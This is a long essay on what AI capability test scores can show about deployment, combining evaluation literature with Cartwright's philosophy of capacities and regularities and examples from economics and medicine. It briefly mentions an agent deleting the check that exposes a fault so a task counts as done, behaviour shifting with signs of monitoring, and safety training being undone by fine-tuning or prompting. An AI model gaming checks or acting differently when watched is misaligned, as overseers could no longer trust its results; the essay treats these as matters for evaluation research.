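# Extrapolating AI capability evaluations to deployment: dispositions, regularities and hidden variables

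## From a test score to a claim about deployment

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. An evaluator chooses the tasks and conditions, runs the system and scores the results. Developers and regulators use such tests to judge whether a system is safe to release, and companies use them to judge whether it could take over some of their work. Most of them care about the test tasks only as evidence about deployment, which is the use of the system outside the test, with its own tasks, tools and users, and often over much longer periods. Burden argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) that evaluation is for prediction. Anyone who declares a system fit for its purpose is predicting that it will do acceptably well on cases nobody has tried yet. People disagree about what justifies making that prediction from a test result, partly because they use the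 key words loosely.

### How a score arises

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in a list of tokens (words and pieces of words) and returns a number for every token that might come next. As Harding and Sharadin explain in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), before this function can be tested, someone must add a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a sampling procedure, which uses the numbers to choose the next token. The test also needs a prompting strategy, a rule for turning a test item into an input. For the pair of numbers 23 and 34, the rule might produce "What is 23 + 34?" or the same question with a few worked sums in front of it, and a model may well score differently on the two.

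The list of choices grows for agents, which are models that work in a loop, running commands or editing files and reading the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) maps the parts of a capability evaluation, including the steps a task requires, the tools available, the settings that control randomness, the budget of tokens or queries, the person or program that judges the output, and the metric that combines those judgements into a single figure. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, adds two choices for agents: the design of the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) and the set-up of the sandbox (the closed-off computer environment in which the agent works).

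A test score may change when the setup around the model changes, even if the model stays the same. So it matters whether the score describes the model alone or the model together with its setup. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) compares a model behind content filters to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but dropping the box tests the glass and the box together.

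*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents draft practices for choosing benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Interpreting the results is outside the document's scope.

### Four claims in one number

Suppose a coding agent attempts 100 programming tasks, once each, and solves 80. It solves 72 of the 80 short tasks (90%) and 8 of the 20 long ones (40%). A software company sees the 80% score and wonders whether to use the agent on the company's code.

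The safest thing the company can conclude is that the agent solved 80 of these 100 tasks. This is a claim about performance, meaning observed success or failure, and it is true unless the scoring went wrong. (Scoring does go wrong. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at a coding task between updates, when the model had merely changed how it formatted its code and the scoring rule could not cope.)

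A bolder reader takes the 80% to mean that the agent would solve about four in five further tasks of the same kind, which is an inference from a sample to the population it came from. NIST's *New Report*, which announced a statistical guide in February 2026, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider set of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators who publish a single percentage often don't specify which one they mean.

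Another claim is that the agent has the capability to fix software. A capability is what a system would succeed at under suitable conditions. What kind of property that is remains in dispute, but it is supposed to explain the scores, and an average describes it poorly. Voudouris and colleagues imagine someone with no theory of heat who wants to measure the temperature of a cup of tea. This person dips in eight things, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a hand, finds that five of them react, and reports a temperature of 62.5%. The figure does rise with hotter tea, but it also depends on which things were dipped in. The agent's 80% has the same defect, because a test with more long tasks would have given the same agent a lower score. Burden recommends reporting something closer to the system itself. For a program that solves mazes, that would be the largest maze it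 can reliably solve, instead of the share of some collection of mazes that it solved. For the coding agent, "90% on short tasks, 40% on long ones" is a step in that direction, but length may be a proxy for whatever makes long tasks hard.

The company needs a claim about whether the agent will succeed on the company's code in deployment. That depends partly on the agent's capability and partly on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do given incentives and cues, as opposed to what it is able to do. An agent that can repair a fault might still delete the check that exposes it, if that also counts as finishing the task. Voudouris and colleagues identify capability by how success changes as a task becomes more demanding, and propensity by how behaviour changes with incentives and with cues such as signs of monitoring. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that its model predicted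 performance better when it included propensities alongside capabilities.

An agent's performance also depends on the company's code, engineers and half-finished documentation, which can help or hurt. An agent that gets stuck alone on a long task might finish it with a programmer's help, and one that did well on tidy test problems might fail in a twenty-year-old codebase. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, observe that a system that scores 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably score about 60% on more questions from that set, but that real-world tasks are not drawn from it. Applying the score to deployment assumes that the test tasks are good proxies for real ones, which there is some reason to doubt. *NIST benchmark reliability* (2026), a response by Princeton researchers to the NIST draft, draws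 on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and finds results consistent with field reports of a gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and in use. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and a general gap would not show how large the gap is for one agent in one company.

### What the margin of error covers

A careful evaluator would print an interval next to the 80%. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, collects every true success rate *p* that sits comfortably with the observed result, where "comfortably" means that 80% lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*:

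|0.80 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100)

Solving for *p* gives a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. The same calculation gives 81% to 95% for the short tasks alone and 22% to 61% for the long ones. The last interval is wide because there are only 20 long tasks.

The interval treats the 100 tasks as independent random picks from a large stock of similar tasks. It allows for the chance that another hundred would have included easier or harder ones, and that the agent might have had better or worse luck on each. According to NIST, a simple calculation over questions suits generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the whole stock. For benchmark accuracy it gives needlessly wide margins, because the questions are fixed and only the agent's own inconsistency can change the score. Neither kind of accuracy is the success rate in deployment, and if the company's tasks come from a different stock,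 the interval doesn't show how far that rate will be from 80%.

More testing of the same sort would not help with that. Had the agent solved 800 tasks out of 1,000, the interval would have shrunk to roughly 77% to 82%, and everything it left out before would still be missing. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, put this in a formula. Classical test theory, which comes from the testing of people, treats a score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. They argue that AI systems break this assumption, because their results shift in systematic ways with things that have little to do with ability, and they write the score on item *i* as

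φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the true score on the item, *s* is the shift due to the phrasing or structure of the question, *r* is the shift due to settings such as randomness, *g* is the shift due to context (such as the standing instructions that precede a user's request), and εᵢ is the random error. The dots stand for further influences. Averaging over many tasks reduces ε, but it doesn't reduce *r* and *g* when every task ran with the same settings and instructions, because every score then includes the same shift.

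An evaluator can record and report some of these influences but doesn't think to measure others. A hidden variable, written *U*, is an unmeasured factor that affects performance and may differ between test and deployment. Suppose each of the 100 tasks came with a clear description of the fault, and the evaluator recorded the length of the tasks but not the clarity of the descriptions. The company's engineers write descriptions like "login broken again". If clarity affects the agent's performance, the 90% score on short tasks may not hold even for short tasks at the company, and the evaluator could not have learned this from the test data.

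### Why "it can" and "it cannot" need different evidence

The agent failed 12 of the 20 long tasks. Does that mean it cannot do them?

According to Harding and Sharadin, machine-learning practitioners work on the assumption that a model can do something if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it does that thing reliably. On this view, finding one such set is enough to show that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks one requires ruling out every set, including those with prompts and tools that nobody has invented yet. Evaluators search for good conditions through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, training and compute to bring out a system's best performance. When elicitation is weak, a failure may reflect the evaluator's effort more than the system's limits.

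Barnett and Thiergart describe a case from 2024 in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. Another team then gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had taken 5% as the model's limit would have been wrong by a factor of twenty. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds.

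Even with the conditions held fixed, one attempt per task can't show whether the agent's 8 out of 20 means that it always solves eight of the long tasks and never the other twelve, or that it has a 40% chance on each. Four attempts per task would separate these cases. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) does this with a ceiling, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once, and a floor, the share that it solves every time. In the first case, both would stay at 40%. In the second, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the success rate per attempt, so with four attempts the ceiling would rise to about 87% and the floor would fall to about 3%. The ceiling is more relevant to a company that can check the agent's work and try again, and the floor is more relevant to one that cannot check it.

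*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as out of a model's reach after no success in 128 attempts, and notes that the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That rate is negligible for many purposes, but a system with a 2.3% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 90% of the time, and a widely used system may make far more attempts than that. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses a much lower threshold for capability, a success rate of between 0.1% and 1%. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time, so whether it "can" do the task depends here on the chosen threshold.

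A success proves only that the system produced the right result in that case, which is less than most people take "it can" to mean. Harding and Sharadin describe a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly answers 57 without doing any addition. Memorisation or luck can also produce correct answers without the ability being tested. So the evidence for "it can" should include success on a range of fresh cases where the trick or the memorised answer would be wrong. An evaluator can finish that work, but the search behind "it cannot" has no natural end, and in practice evaluators settle for a weaker claim. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart allow that it might be enough to show that evaluators who are better at elicitation than any likely attacker failed to elicit the capability. This claim depends on people's skill as well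 as the system, and it lapses once the attackers improve.

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what the 80% could be evidence for. Voudouris and colleagues hold that capabilities and propensities are dispositions, stable properties like the fragility of a glass. They think a test can measure these and support predictions beyond the cases tried, provided that it deliberately varies the demands of its tasks rather than just averaging over whatever tasks were available. A more cautious view is that the test has revealed a pattern that holds as long as the test's conditions do, which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright would call a regularity and not yet a capacity. Each step outside those conditions then needs its own support. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, by Trott, likewise treats many of the difficulties of research on language models as questions about the limits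 of extrapolation. Barnett and Thiergart argue that observed behaviour, however thoroughly evaluators test it, cannot show how much a system could do at its best or how it would act in a situation unlike any they have tried.

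## Cartwright's distinction between capacities and regularities

Cartwright developed this distinction using cases from physics and economics. A regularity is a pattern in which a certain result follows whenever things are arranged in a certain way. A capacity is a stable causal power that a thing has because of one of its features, and that it keeps even in arrangements where the usual result does not follow. "Aspirin relieves headaches" could describe either one. In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), Cartwright argues that the general causal claims of science ascribe capacities. On this reading, the sentence means that aspirin has the power to relieve headaches, which it might have even if many headaches persist after people take it.

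Anyone who applies a test result in a new setting relies on reading it as either a regularity or a capacity. A capacity gives some grounds for expecting the same result when conditions change, though far from enough to predict it, while a bare regularity gives none.

### Machines that make regularities

Kepler noted that Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Cartwright (1999), in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of her book *The Dappled World*, asks what it takes to produce such a regularity. The components are a sun of mass *M*, a planet of mass *m* at a distance *r*, and an attraction between them of strength *GMm*/*r*², where *G* is a constant. Newton proved that such an attraction can produce the ellipse, but his proof assumes that nothing else disturbs the pair. When other planets also pull on Mars, its orbit deviates from this ellipse.

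Cartwright calls the whole arrangement a nomological machine, from the Greek word for law. Its parts have stable capacities and are arranged in a fixed enough way, in a stable enough environment, and the machine is shielded from outside influences. When it runs repeatedly, it produces a regularity. The solar system is one of the few nomological machines that occur naturally. People build most of the others, typically in laboratories.

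The resulting regularity holds *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". The philosopher Carl Hoefer suggests "when conditions are right" as a better paraphrase in his introduction to *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science* (Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens, 2008). Kepler's law holds while the machine runs properly, and someone who knew only that law could not predict what would happen if another star drifted past.

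Astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit Newton's principles predicted, and their search for the cause led to Neptune. Richard Feynman took this as an example of one law helping people find new things. Cartwright instead thinks it shows that the astronomers had described the machine wrongly, by leaving out a body that broke its shielding. In her view, they could correct the description because they knew what masses do to one another, and not only the pattern of the planets' orbits.

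Cartwright claims that regularities appear *only* where there is a machine. She offers this as a prediction that the explanation of any regularity you judge reliable and think you understand will describe something that deserves to be called a machine. This is less risky than it sounds, since she counts even a lever as a simple machine whose shielding is too obvious to notice. In *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, Leuridan (2010) attacks the related idea that mechanisms could replace laws. He argues that mechanisms must rest on stable regularities, while stable regularities need not rest on mechanisms. Cartwright does write that capacities are basic and that laws hold because of them. But in *Aristotelian natures and the modern experimental method*, the next chapter of her book, she explains that claims about capacities are no truer or more necessary than claims about regularities.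 She considers knowledge of capacities more basic because it covers more and is useful in more places. Her argument about test results needs only this weaker claim.

### A tax that lowers a price

The same capacity can have opposite results in different arrangements. One of Cartwright's examples, which she worked on with Julian Reiss, comes from the economist Harold Hotelling. A tax on a product normally raises its price, but under Hotelling's equations the same tax can lower it.

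Producers must pay a tax of 17 pence on each unit of good 1, so after the market settles, the price buyers pay must be 17 pence higher than the price producers need. Suppose that good 1 is the only good. Each extra unit on the market lowers what buyers will pay by 1 penny and raises what producers need by 10 pence. Removing a unit therefore opens a gap of 11 pence between the two prices, and producers have to cut output by 17/11 units, or about 1.5, to open a gap of 17 pence. The price to buyers rises by about 1.5 pence.

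Now add good 2. Buyers treat the goods as substitutes, so each extra unit of one lowers what they will pay for the other by 1 penny. Both goods need the same machinery, so each extra unit of one raises what producers need for the other by 3 pence. For good 2 itself, an extra unit lowers what buyers will pay by 2 pence and raises what producers need by 1. If *x* and *y* are the changes in the quantities of goods 1 and 2, then

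−11*x* − 4*y* = 17

−4*x* − 3*y* = 0

The first line sets the gap for good 1 equal to the tax, and the second keeps the gap for the untaxed good at zero. The solution is *x* = −3 and *y* = 4. Producers make three fewer units of good 1 and use the spare machinery to make four more of good 2. The reduced supply of good 1 raises its price by 3 pence, but the extra supply of good 2 lowers the price of good 1 by 4 pence, so buyers pay a penny less for the taxed good.

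The tax acted in the same way in both economies, by forcing a 17-penny gap between what buyers pay and what producers keep. Whether the price rose or fell depended on the rest of the economy. The tax's capacity to affect prices was at work in both, even though the regularity "taxes raise prices" holds only in some economies. An economist who had studied a thousand one-good economies would have seen taxes raise prices every time, and would still have predicted the wrong direction for the next economy if it had two goods.

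Cartwright gives a similar case from physics. Two electrons repel each other, so one expects them to move apart. Her colleague Towfic Shomar designed an arrangement in which the repulsion drives one electron into a magnetic field, which bends its path into an insulated chamber. With the right dimensions, the electron ends up closer to the other one than it started.

Hoefer finds Cartwright's case for stable capacities stronger in physics than in economics. He quotes her observation that Keynes doubted whether stable capacities govern economic life, while John Stuart Mill believed that they do. So a subject can have many measurable patterns without capacities behind them, and whether it has capacities needs to be investigated.

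### One manifestation or many

Cartwright says that words for dispositions, as people usually understand them, correspond one-to-one with regularities. "Fragile", for example, corresponds to breaking when struck. Her capacities have no single typical manifestation. She borrows a comparison from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who noted that a baker can be baking now, but a grocer is never "grocing". The grocer sells sugar, weighs tea or wraps butter. Likewise, charged bodies attract and repel, but how they move as a result depends on where they are. Readers who prefer the older word can call a capacity a highly generic disposition. In *What makes a capacity a disposition?* (2007), Cartwright treats capacities as akin to dispositions but denies that statements about them reduce to "if" statements about other kinds of property.

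The best-known attempt at such a reduction is the simple conditional analysis, under which a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C came about. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it.

One problem for this analysis is the mask, which blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition, as the protective box does for the glass in Voudouris and colleagues' comparison. Stathis Psillos, in an essay in the same collection, describes a man who survives a snakebite because he has taken an antidote, even though the venom was deadly. In both cases the disposition is present, but the conditional is false.

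A fink changes the disposition itself when the test begins, rather than only blocking the effect. For example, a device on a live wire could cut the current as soon as a conductor touches it, so the wire would fail the test although it was live beforehand. A fink can also work in reverse, switching on the current in a dead wire at the first touch so that the wire passes. An evaluator who trains a model on a task to find out whether it can already do the task runs the same risk, since the training may supply the ability.

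Adding "and nothing interferes" to the conditional helps only if we can say what counts as interference. If it means anything that stops the glass from breaking, the conditional becomes trivial, because it means only that the glass would break unless it didn't. Cartwright thinks nobody can define interference without mentioning capacities. To calculate how two charged bodies will move, a physicist adds up the electrical and gravitational forces between them. The physicist must assume that nothing prevents either body from exerting those forces, that no other forces act, and that everything able to affect the motion counts as a force. Each assumption is about what things have the power to do and whether anything hinders them.

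### What leaves the laboratory

Experimenters go to great trouble to exclude outside influences. Gravity Probe B, one of Cartwright's favourite examples, placed gyroscopes in a supercooled vessel in space to measure a slight drift in the direction of their spin. Almost everyone interested in the result wants to learn something that applies beyond those conditions.

If such an experiment established only a regularity about how much gyroscopes drift inside this vessel with this shielding, it would give no guidance outside the vessel, where conditions differ. Yet scientists and engineers constantly use results from shielded experiments where many causes act together, and they often succeed. Cartwright concludes that they must assume that the experiment measured what a cause contributes, and that the cause still contributes it without the shield. She claims that capacities "are measured if anything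 is". Cartwright and Pemberton (2011) generalise the argument in *Aristotelian powers*, holding that powers make the best sense of the methods scientists use to infer and test causes.

Hoefer prefers a different explanation of that success. Perhaps the experiment uncovered a law that holds everywhere, and complications outside the experiment hide it. When a child picks up a ball and carries it off, the ball does not move as it would under gravity alone. On this view, the laws of physics still determine the total force on the ball, even if nobody could calculate it. Cartwright calls this view fundamentalism, and replies in an essay against it that a law can be true of behaviour in highly structured, manufactured settings without holding everywhere. She told an interviewer for *How the laws of physics still lie*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, that generalising beyond such settings seemed to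 her "a kind of leap of faith".

Supposing that a *capacity* survives outside the shield is an induction, and it can fail, but it is a smaller leap than supposing that a regularity does. Someone who exports a regularity predicts what will happen, while someone who exports a capacity claims only that the cause will still make its contribution, which other causes may swamp. Cartwright accepts this limitation, writing that knowledge of capacities suggests strategies but does not underwrite conclusions. Reliable prediction still needs a regularity, so somebody has to find or build a suitable machine in the new setting.

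### Does a capacity add anything to the evidence?

Cartwright considers an objection to her own view, adapted from arguments by the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Arthur Fine. Nobody observes a capacity, the objection goes, so her reasons for believing in one must ultimately come from observed behaviour, and she ought to be able to reason directly from that behaviour to her conclusions. Talk of capacities may then be a convenient shorthand, but it adds no information.

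Psillos strengthens the objection. If aspirin has relieved many headaches, ordinary induction supports the claim that it relieves headaches when conditions are right. That evidence doesn't establish that aspirin has the capacity even when the headache persists. Cartwright holds that a single case may reveal a capacity, but Psillos asks how we could tell from one case whether the effect came from a capacity or from luck. If capacities may exist without ever producing their effects, someone could claim that every stone has a capacity to rise that something always blocks.

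He also describes taking an aspirin while his daughter, who has colic, keeps screaming, and his headache doesn't go away. He could say that loud screaming has the capacity to neutralise aspirin and milder screaming the capacity to let it work. With enough additions like these, the claim about aspirin would fit any outcome, so it couldn't be used to predict whether a headache will go away.

Cartwright answers that the evidence was never free of capacities. The objection assumes that we have pure observations, which can be described without mentioning what things can do, and she regards these as a philosopher's invention. In her view, people experience pinches that hurt and aspirins that help, and even redness involves a capacity to look a certain way in normal circumstances. This is a good reason not to demand that every capacity claim be translatable into capacity-free language. But it does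 little to solve Psillos's problem, because someone who agrees that the world is full of capacities can still ask for evidence of a particular one.

Another essay in the collection, by Christoph Schmidt-Petri, led Cartwright to a more useful reply. Mill had written that causes have "tendencies", and she had counted him as an ally. Schmidt-Petri argues that Mill was only describing how causes combine. If a stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it at the same rate, the water ends at the same level as if the stream had run first and the drain afterwards. Mill called this kind of combination mechanical. In the other kind, which he called chemical, the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect, and people have to try the combination to see what happens. On this reading, a tendency is only a regularity in how certain causes add up.

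Cartwright concedes that Schmidt-Petri is probably right about Mill, but she denies that the necessary regularities exist. A regularity that gave the actual acceleration of one object, even with gravity as the only force, would need a term for every piece of matter in the universe, and circumstances that complicated never occur twice. A physicist can instead carry the contribution of each cause from one case to the next, along with a rule for adding the contributions up. Cartwright makes this point about the laws of physics, but it also suggests that Psillos is entitled to ask for capacity claims with enough detail about the strengths of capacities and how they combine to rule out some outcomes.

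### Randomised trials and support factors

Cartwright later applied the distinction to medicine and social policy, where the shielded experiment is usually a randomised trial. Researchers assign people by chance to receive a treatment or not, so that other influences should balance out between the groups. Pearce, Raman and Turner (2015), in *Randomised trials in context*, summarise her view that a successful trial provides good evidence that the treatment had a positive effect in some of the participants. Doctors want to know whether it will work in some of *their* patients, and a trial on its own is poor evidence for that. The treatment must have a stable capacity that it would also have among those patients, and they must have the right support factors, which are the conditions a cause needs to produce its effect. For an antibiotic, one support factor is that the bacteria are susceptible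 to it.

Suppose a drug prevents ten heart attacks per hundred patients in those who have some support factor, and none in anyone else. If half the participants in a trial have the factor, the trial will show five heart attacks prevented per hundred. In a town where one patient in ten has it, the same drug will prevent one per hundred, even if the trial was sound, because fewer patients there have the factor.

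To judge whether a treatment will work in a new population, it is better to ask which factors the treatment depends on and look for those than to follow the usual advice and check that the new population resembles the old one. According to Pearce and colleagues, Cartwright finds the request for resemblance confused, demanding and wasteful. No two populations are alike in everything, and most of the differences don't matter.

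The researchers Petticrew and Chalmers replied that the extra evidence is often already available. They would instead follow a suggestion by Rothwell and treat a trial's results as valid elsewhere unless there is a specific reason for doubt. That seems a sensible default when many trials in very different populations agree, since the agreement is evidence that the effect does not depend on anything peculiar to one population. It is harder to defend for a single trial. Even Rothwell's rule requires enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a reason for doubt.

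A recent dispute in cardiology shows both the appeal and the dangers of Cartwright's approach. Beta-blockers reduce the heart's demand for oxygen and suppress abnormal rhythms. Two large trials tested whether these drugs still help patients whose hearts pump fairly well after a heart attack, and *When randomization is not enough* (Omerovic, Råmunddal and colleagues, 2026) compares the results. REBOOT, with 8,505 patients in Spain and Italy, found no significant reduction in deaths or major heart problems. BETAMI-DANBLOCK, with 5,574 patients in Norway and Denmark, found that beta-blockers reduced the rate of a combined set of bad outcomes by about 15% (hazard ratio 0.85, 95% interval 0.75 to 0.98). Most of the reduction came from fewer non-fatal heart attacks, and deaths did not fall.

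Many cardiologists attributed the difference to a single variable, the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. A pooled analysis had found a benefit in patients with a fraction of 40% to 49%. Omerovic and colleagues object that 85% of the patients in the Scandinavian trial had a fraction of at least 50%, and that its result for the 40–49% group was not significant on its own (0.82, from 0.65 to 1.02). Following Cartwright, they suggest that the drugs have the same capacity everywhere, but that the two regions differ in conditions that affect whether it shows. Rehabilitation in Spain and Italy may be so thorough that beta-blockers add little. Long Nordic winters may strain the heart in a way that the drugs relieve. Gene variants that slow the breakdown of metoprolol, the main drug in the Scandinavian trial, are relatively common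 in Scandinavia, so patients there might get more from the same dose.

There may be no real difference to explain. The two trials' intervals overlap, and one result can be significant and the other not without the two differing significantly from each other. The trials also counted different outcomes, and the Scandinavian patients had more heart trouble overall, which made a modest effect easier to detect. The gene explanation is also weaker because the patients in REBOOT took a different drug, bisoprolol. Omerovic and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and describe their explanations as hypotheses formed after seeing the results. They also mention a separate pooled analysis that found no overall benefit for patients with a fraction of 50% or more, but reply that so few trials could hardly have revealed differences between settings.

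That may be so, but this move worried Psillos, because a believer in the capacity can answer any disappointing trial by pointing to a missing support factor. Omerovic and colleagues try to guard against this by requiring that a proposed factor be biologically plausible, testable and specified in advance. They want future trials to record patients' gene variants and the intensity of their rehabilitation from the start. If slow breakdown of metoprolol explains the benefit, patients with gene variants that slow its breakdown should benefit more than other patients in the same country. A trial that found no such difference would count against the explanation.

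### Telling a capacity from a regularity

Cartwright contrasts charge with irritability. She admits to being irritable, and her family has seen it in many ways, but nobody can point to anything that makes her irritable apart from the outbursts themselves. Physicists, however, can establish that a body is charged without waiting to see it repel something. So one test of a supposed capacity is whether anyone can identify the feature behind it independently of the successes it is meant to explain. Glennan (1997) adds that a thing's structure can usually explain its capacities, so an investigator who knows the structure has some idea of which changes a capacity will survive. The coding agent's score of 80 out of 100 test tasks does not by itself identify the feature behind its successes.

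It also helps to deliberately change the arrangement to one where the regularity should break down, because a capacity and a regularity lead to the same prediction when conditions stay the same. Someone who understands how a tax works can calculate in advance that the price will fall in the two-good economy, whereas someone who has only seen prices rise will predict another rise. With the agent, an evaluator might remove the documentation or replace the tools and predict how far its success rate should drop, which is much more useful than explaining the drop afterwards.

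When a prediction fails, someone who believes in a capacity will blame interference, as astronomers did when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Their explanation was justified because other people could see the interfering planet, Neptune, through a telescope. Psillos had no comparable evidence that his daughter's screams had a power to disable aspirin. Blaming interference requires evidence independent of the failed prediction, ideally from removing the interfering factor and seeing the effect return.

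The most demanding test is whether causes measured separately can predict what happens when they are combined. Coulomb's law gives the exact force between two charges, and physicists have a rule for adding that force to others, so they can calculate the combined effect. Suppose the coding agent solves 90% of short tasks with clear descriptions, 40% of long tasks with clear descriptions and 70% of short tasks with vague ones. Length then lowers its success rate by 50 percentage points and vagueness by 20. If these effects add, it should solve 20% of long tasks with vague descriptions. Addition may be the wrong rule for percentages, but the evaluator can choose a rule before running the test and check whether it holds for combinations that weren't used to choose it. If no rule works, the agent's performance is closer to what Mill called chemical combination, and the evaluator will have to test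 each combination.

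## The case that evaluations can measure dispositions

Anyone who thinks evaluations reveal a lasting property of an AI system has to define that property without just repeating the scores, and explain how behaviour can be evidence of it. Harding and Sharadin begin with a definition that philosophers have applied to human abilities since the early twentieth century. On this definition, called the conditional analysis, a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. A swimmer standing on dry land can still swim, because she would swim if she got into the water and tried.

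### What a model does when it tries

A language model may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, so Harding and Sharadin count it as "trying" to add two numbers if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding them. On their account, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds, across instances of the task, whenever it tries.

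An evaluator can check whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. If it is trying, its output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording does. A model that is trying to add should give a new answer to "What is 23 + 34?" if the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, and the same answer if the evaluator only rewords the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to output 57 whatever the question would still answer 57 after the numbers change, which shows that it wasn't trying to add. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might also answer 57, but its answer would vary when only the wording changed.

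Researchers have found similar coincidences in real models. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. BERT relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

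The word "reliably" is needed to exclude luck, because a program that picked every word at random could produce any answer that a language model produces, but not consistently. How consistent the successes must be depends on the stakes. For a harmful capability such as producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure. The evaluator runs many test items under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and calculates the success rate on the rest. Suppose that in 5 of its 12 failures on long tasks, the coding agent only asked for permission to edit the files and stopped. Without those five, it solved 8 of 15 long tasks, or 53% instead of 40%. The evaluator must decide what counts as an attempt before seeing the results, or any failure could be relabelled a non-attempt. Even then, if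 the agent stopped on the five hardest tasks, 53% would overstate its ability. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of items.

They also admit that the check for trying has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. No behavioural check can distinguish two abilities that lead to the same behaviour in all conditions. An evaluator who needs to distinguish them may have to look inside the model.

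### What prompts and training change

Separating attempts from successes splits a success rate into two factors:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula ignores accidental successes.

This helps explain why different prompting methods work. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. Harding and Sharadin suggest it works partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task rather than another, which raises the first factor. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps, which raises the second.

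The split matters most for safety training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a model according to people's preferences between its outputs. Suppose a model attempts 90% of harmful requests before this training and 2% afterwards, and succeeds in half of its attempts both times. Its overall success rate falls from 45% to 1%, though it is as capable as before. Harding and Sharadin think this is roughly what happens. The training involves few updates compared with the original training, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and the right prompts get around it.

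Strictly, they treat a fine-tuned model as a new model. But if very little fine-tuning produces a behaviour, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability. The evidence weakens with more training, because the training may then be acting as a fink.

Perfect safety training would be a problem for the definition. If a model never attempts to write hate speech, whatever anyone types, it seems natural to say that it has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it *would* succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the definition could require some action leading to the result to be practically available to the model, with availability measured by how probable the relevant outputs are. This gives the natural answer, but it makes the capability depend partly on what the model tends to do, and the split was supposed to keep those two things separate.

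The definition also depends on which background conditions count. Harding and Sharadin treat the model as the mathematical function at its core, so evaluators may vary the prompt, the sampling and the scaffolding as they search for a capability. They regard what counts as the model as largely a convention, and suggest that anything held fixed in every evaluation can be part of it. They also think a fair comparison tests each model in the conditions that suit it best, because identical conditions can handicap one model more than another.

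A company needs to know whether a system has a narrower, deployment-specific capability. To test for it, an evaluator would fix whatever the developer fixes, vary only what users control, and choose test items like those in deployment. A system that has memorised every question it will ever face has this narrower capability but not the general one, and a perfect content filter may leave a system with only the general capability.

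### Failures with other causes

A failed attempt does not prove that a system lacks a capability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They point out that people readily doubt whether a model's success shows competence but seldom doubt whether its failure shows incompetence. A student who can't do a sum in her head may solve it with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf describe several auxiliary factors that affect language models, meaning causes of failure that are not part of the competence being tested.

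A test may demand abilities besides the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, without asking the question. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, which suggests that some models could track grammar but struggled to answer questions about it. Extra demands can also distort comparisons between models and people. In one study, people beat models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

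A model may also have too little computation to answer correctly. Geiping and colleagues built one that can process a question repeatedly before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it interpreted a sentence in which someone putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing, but the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

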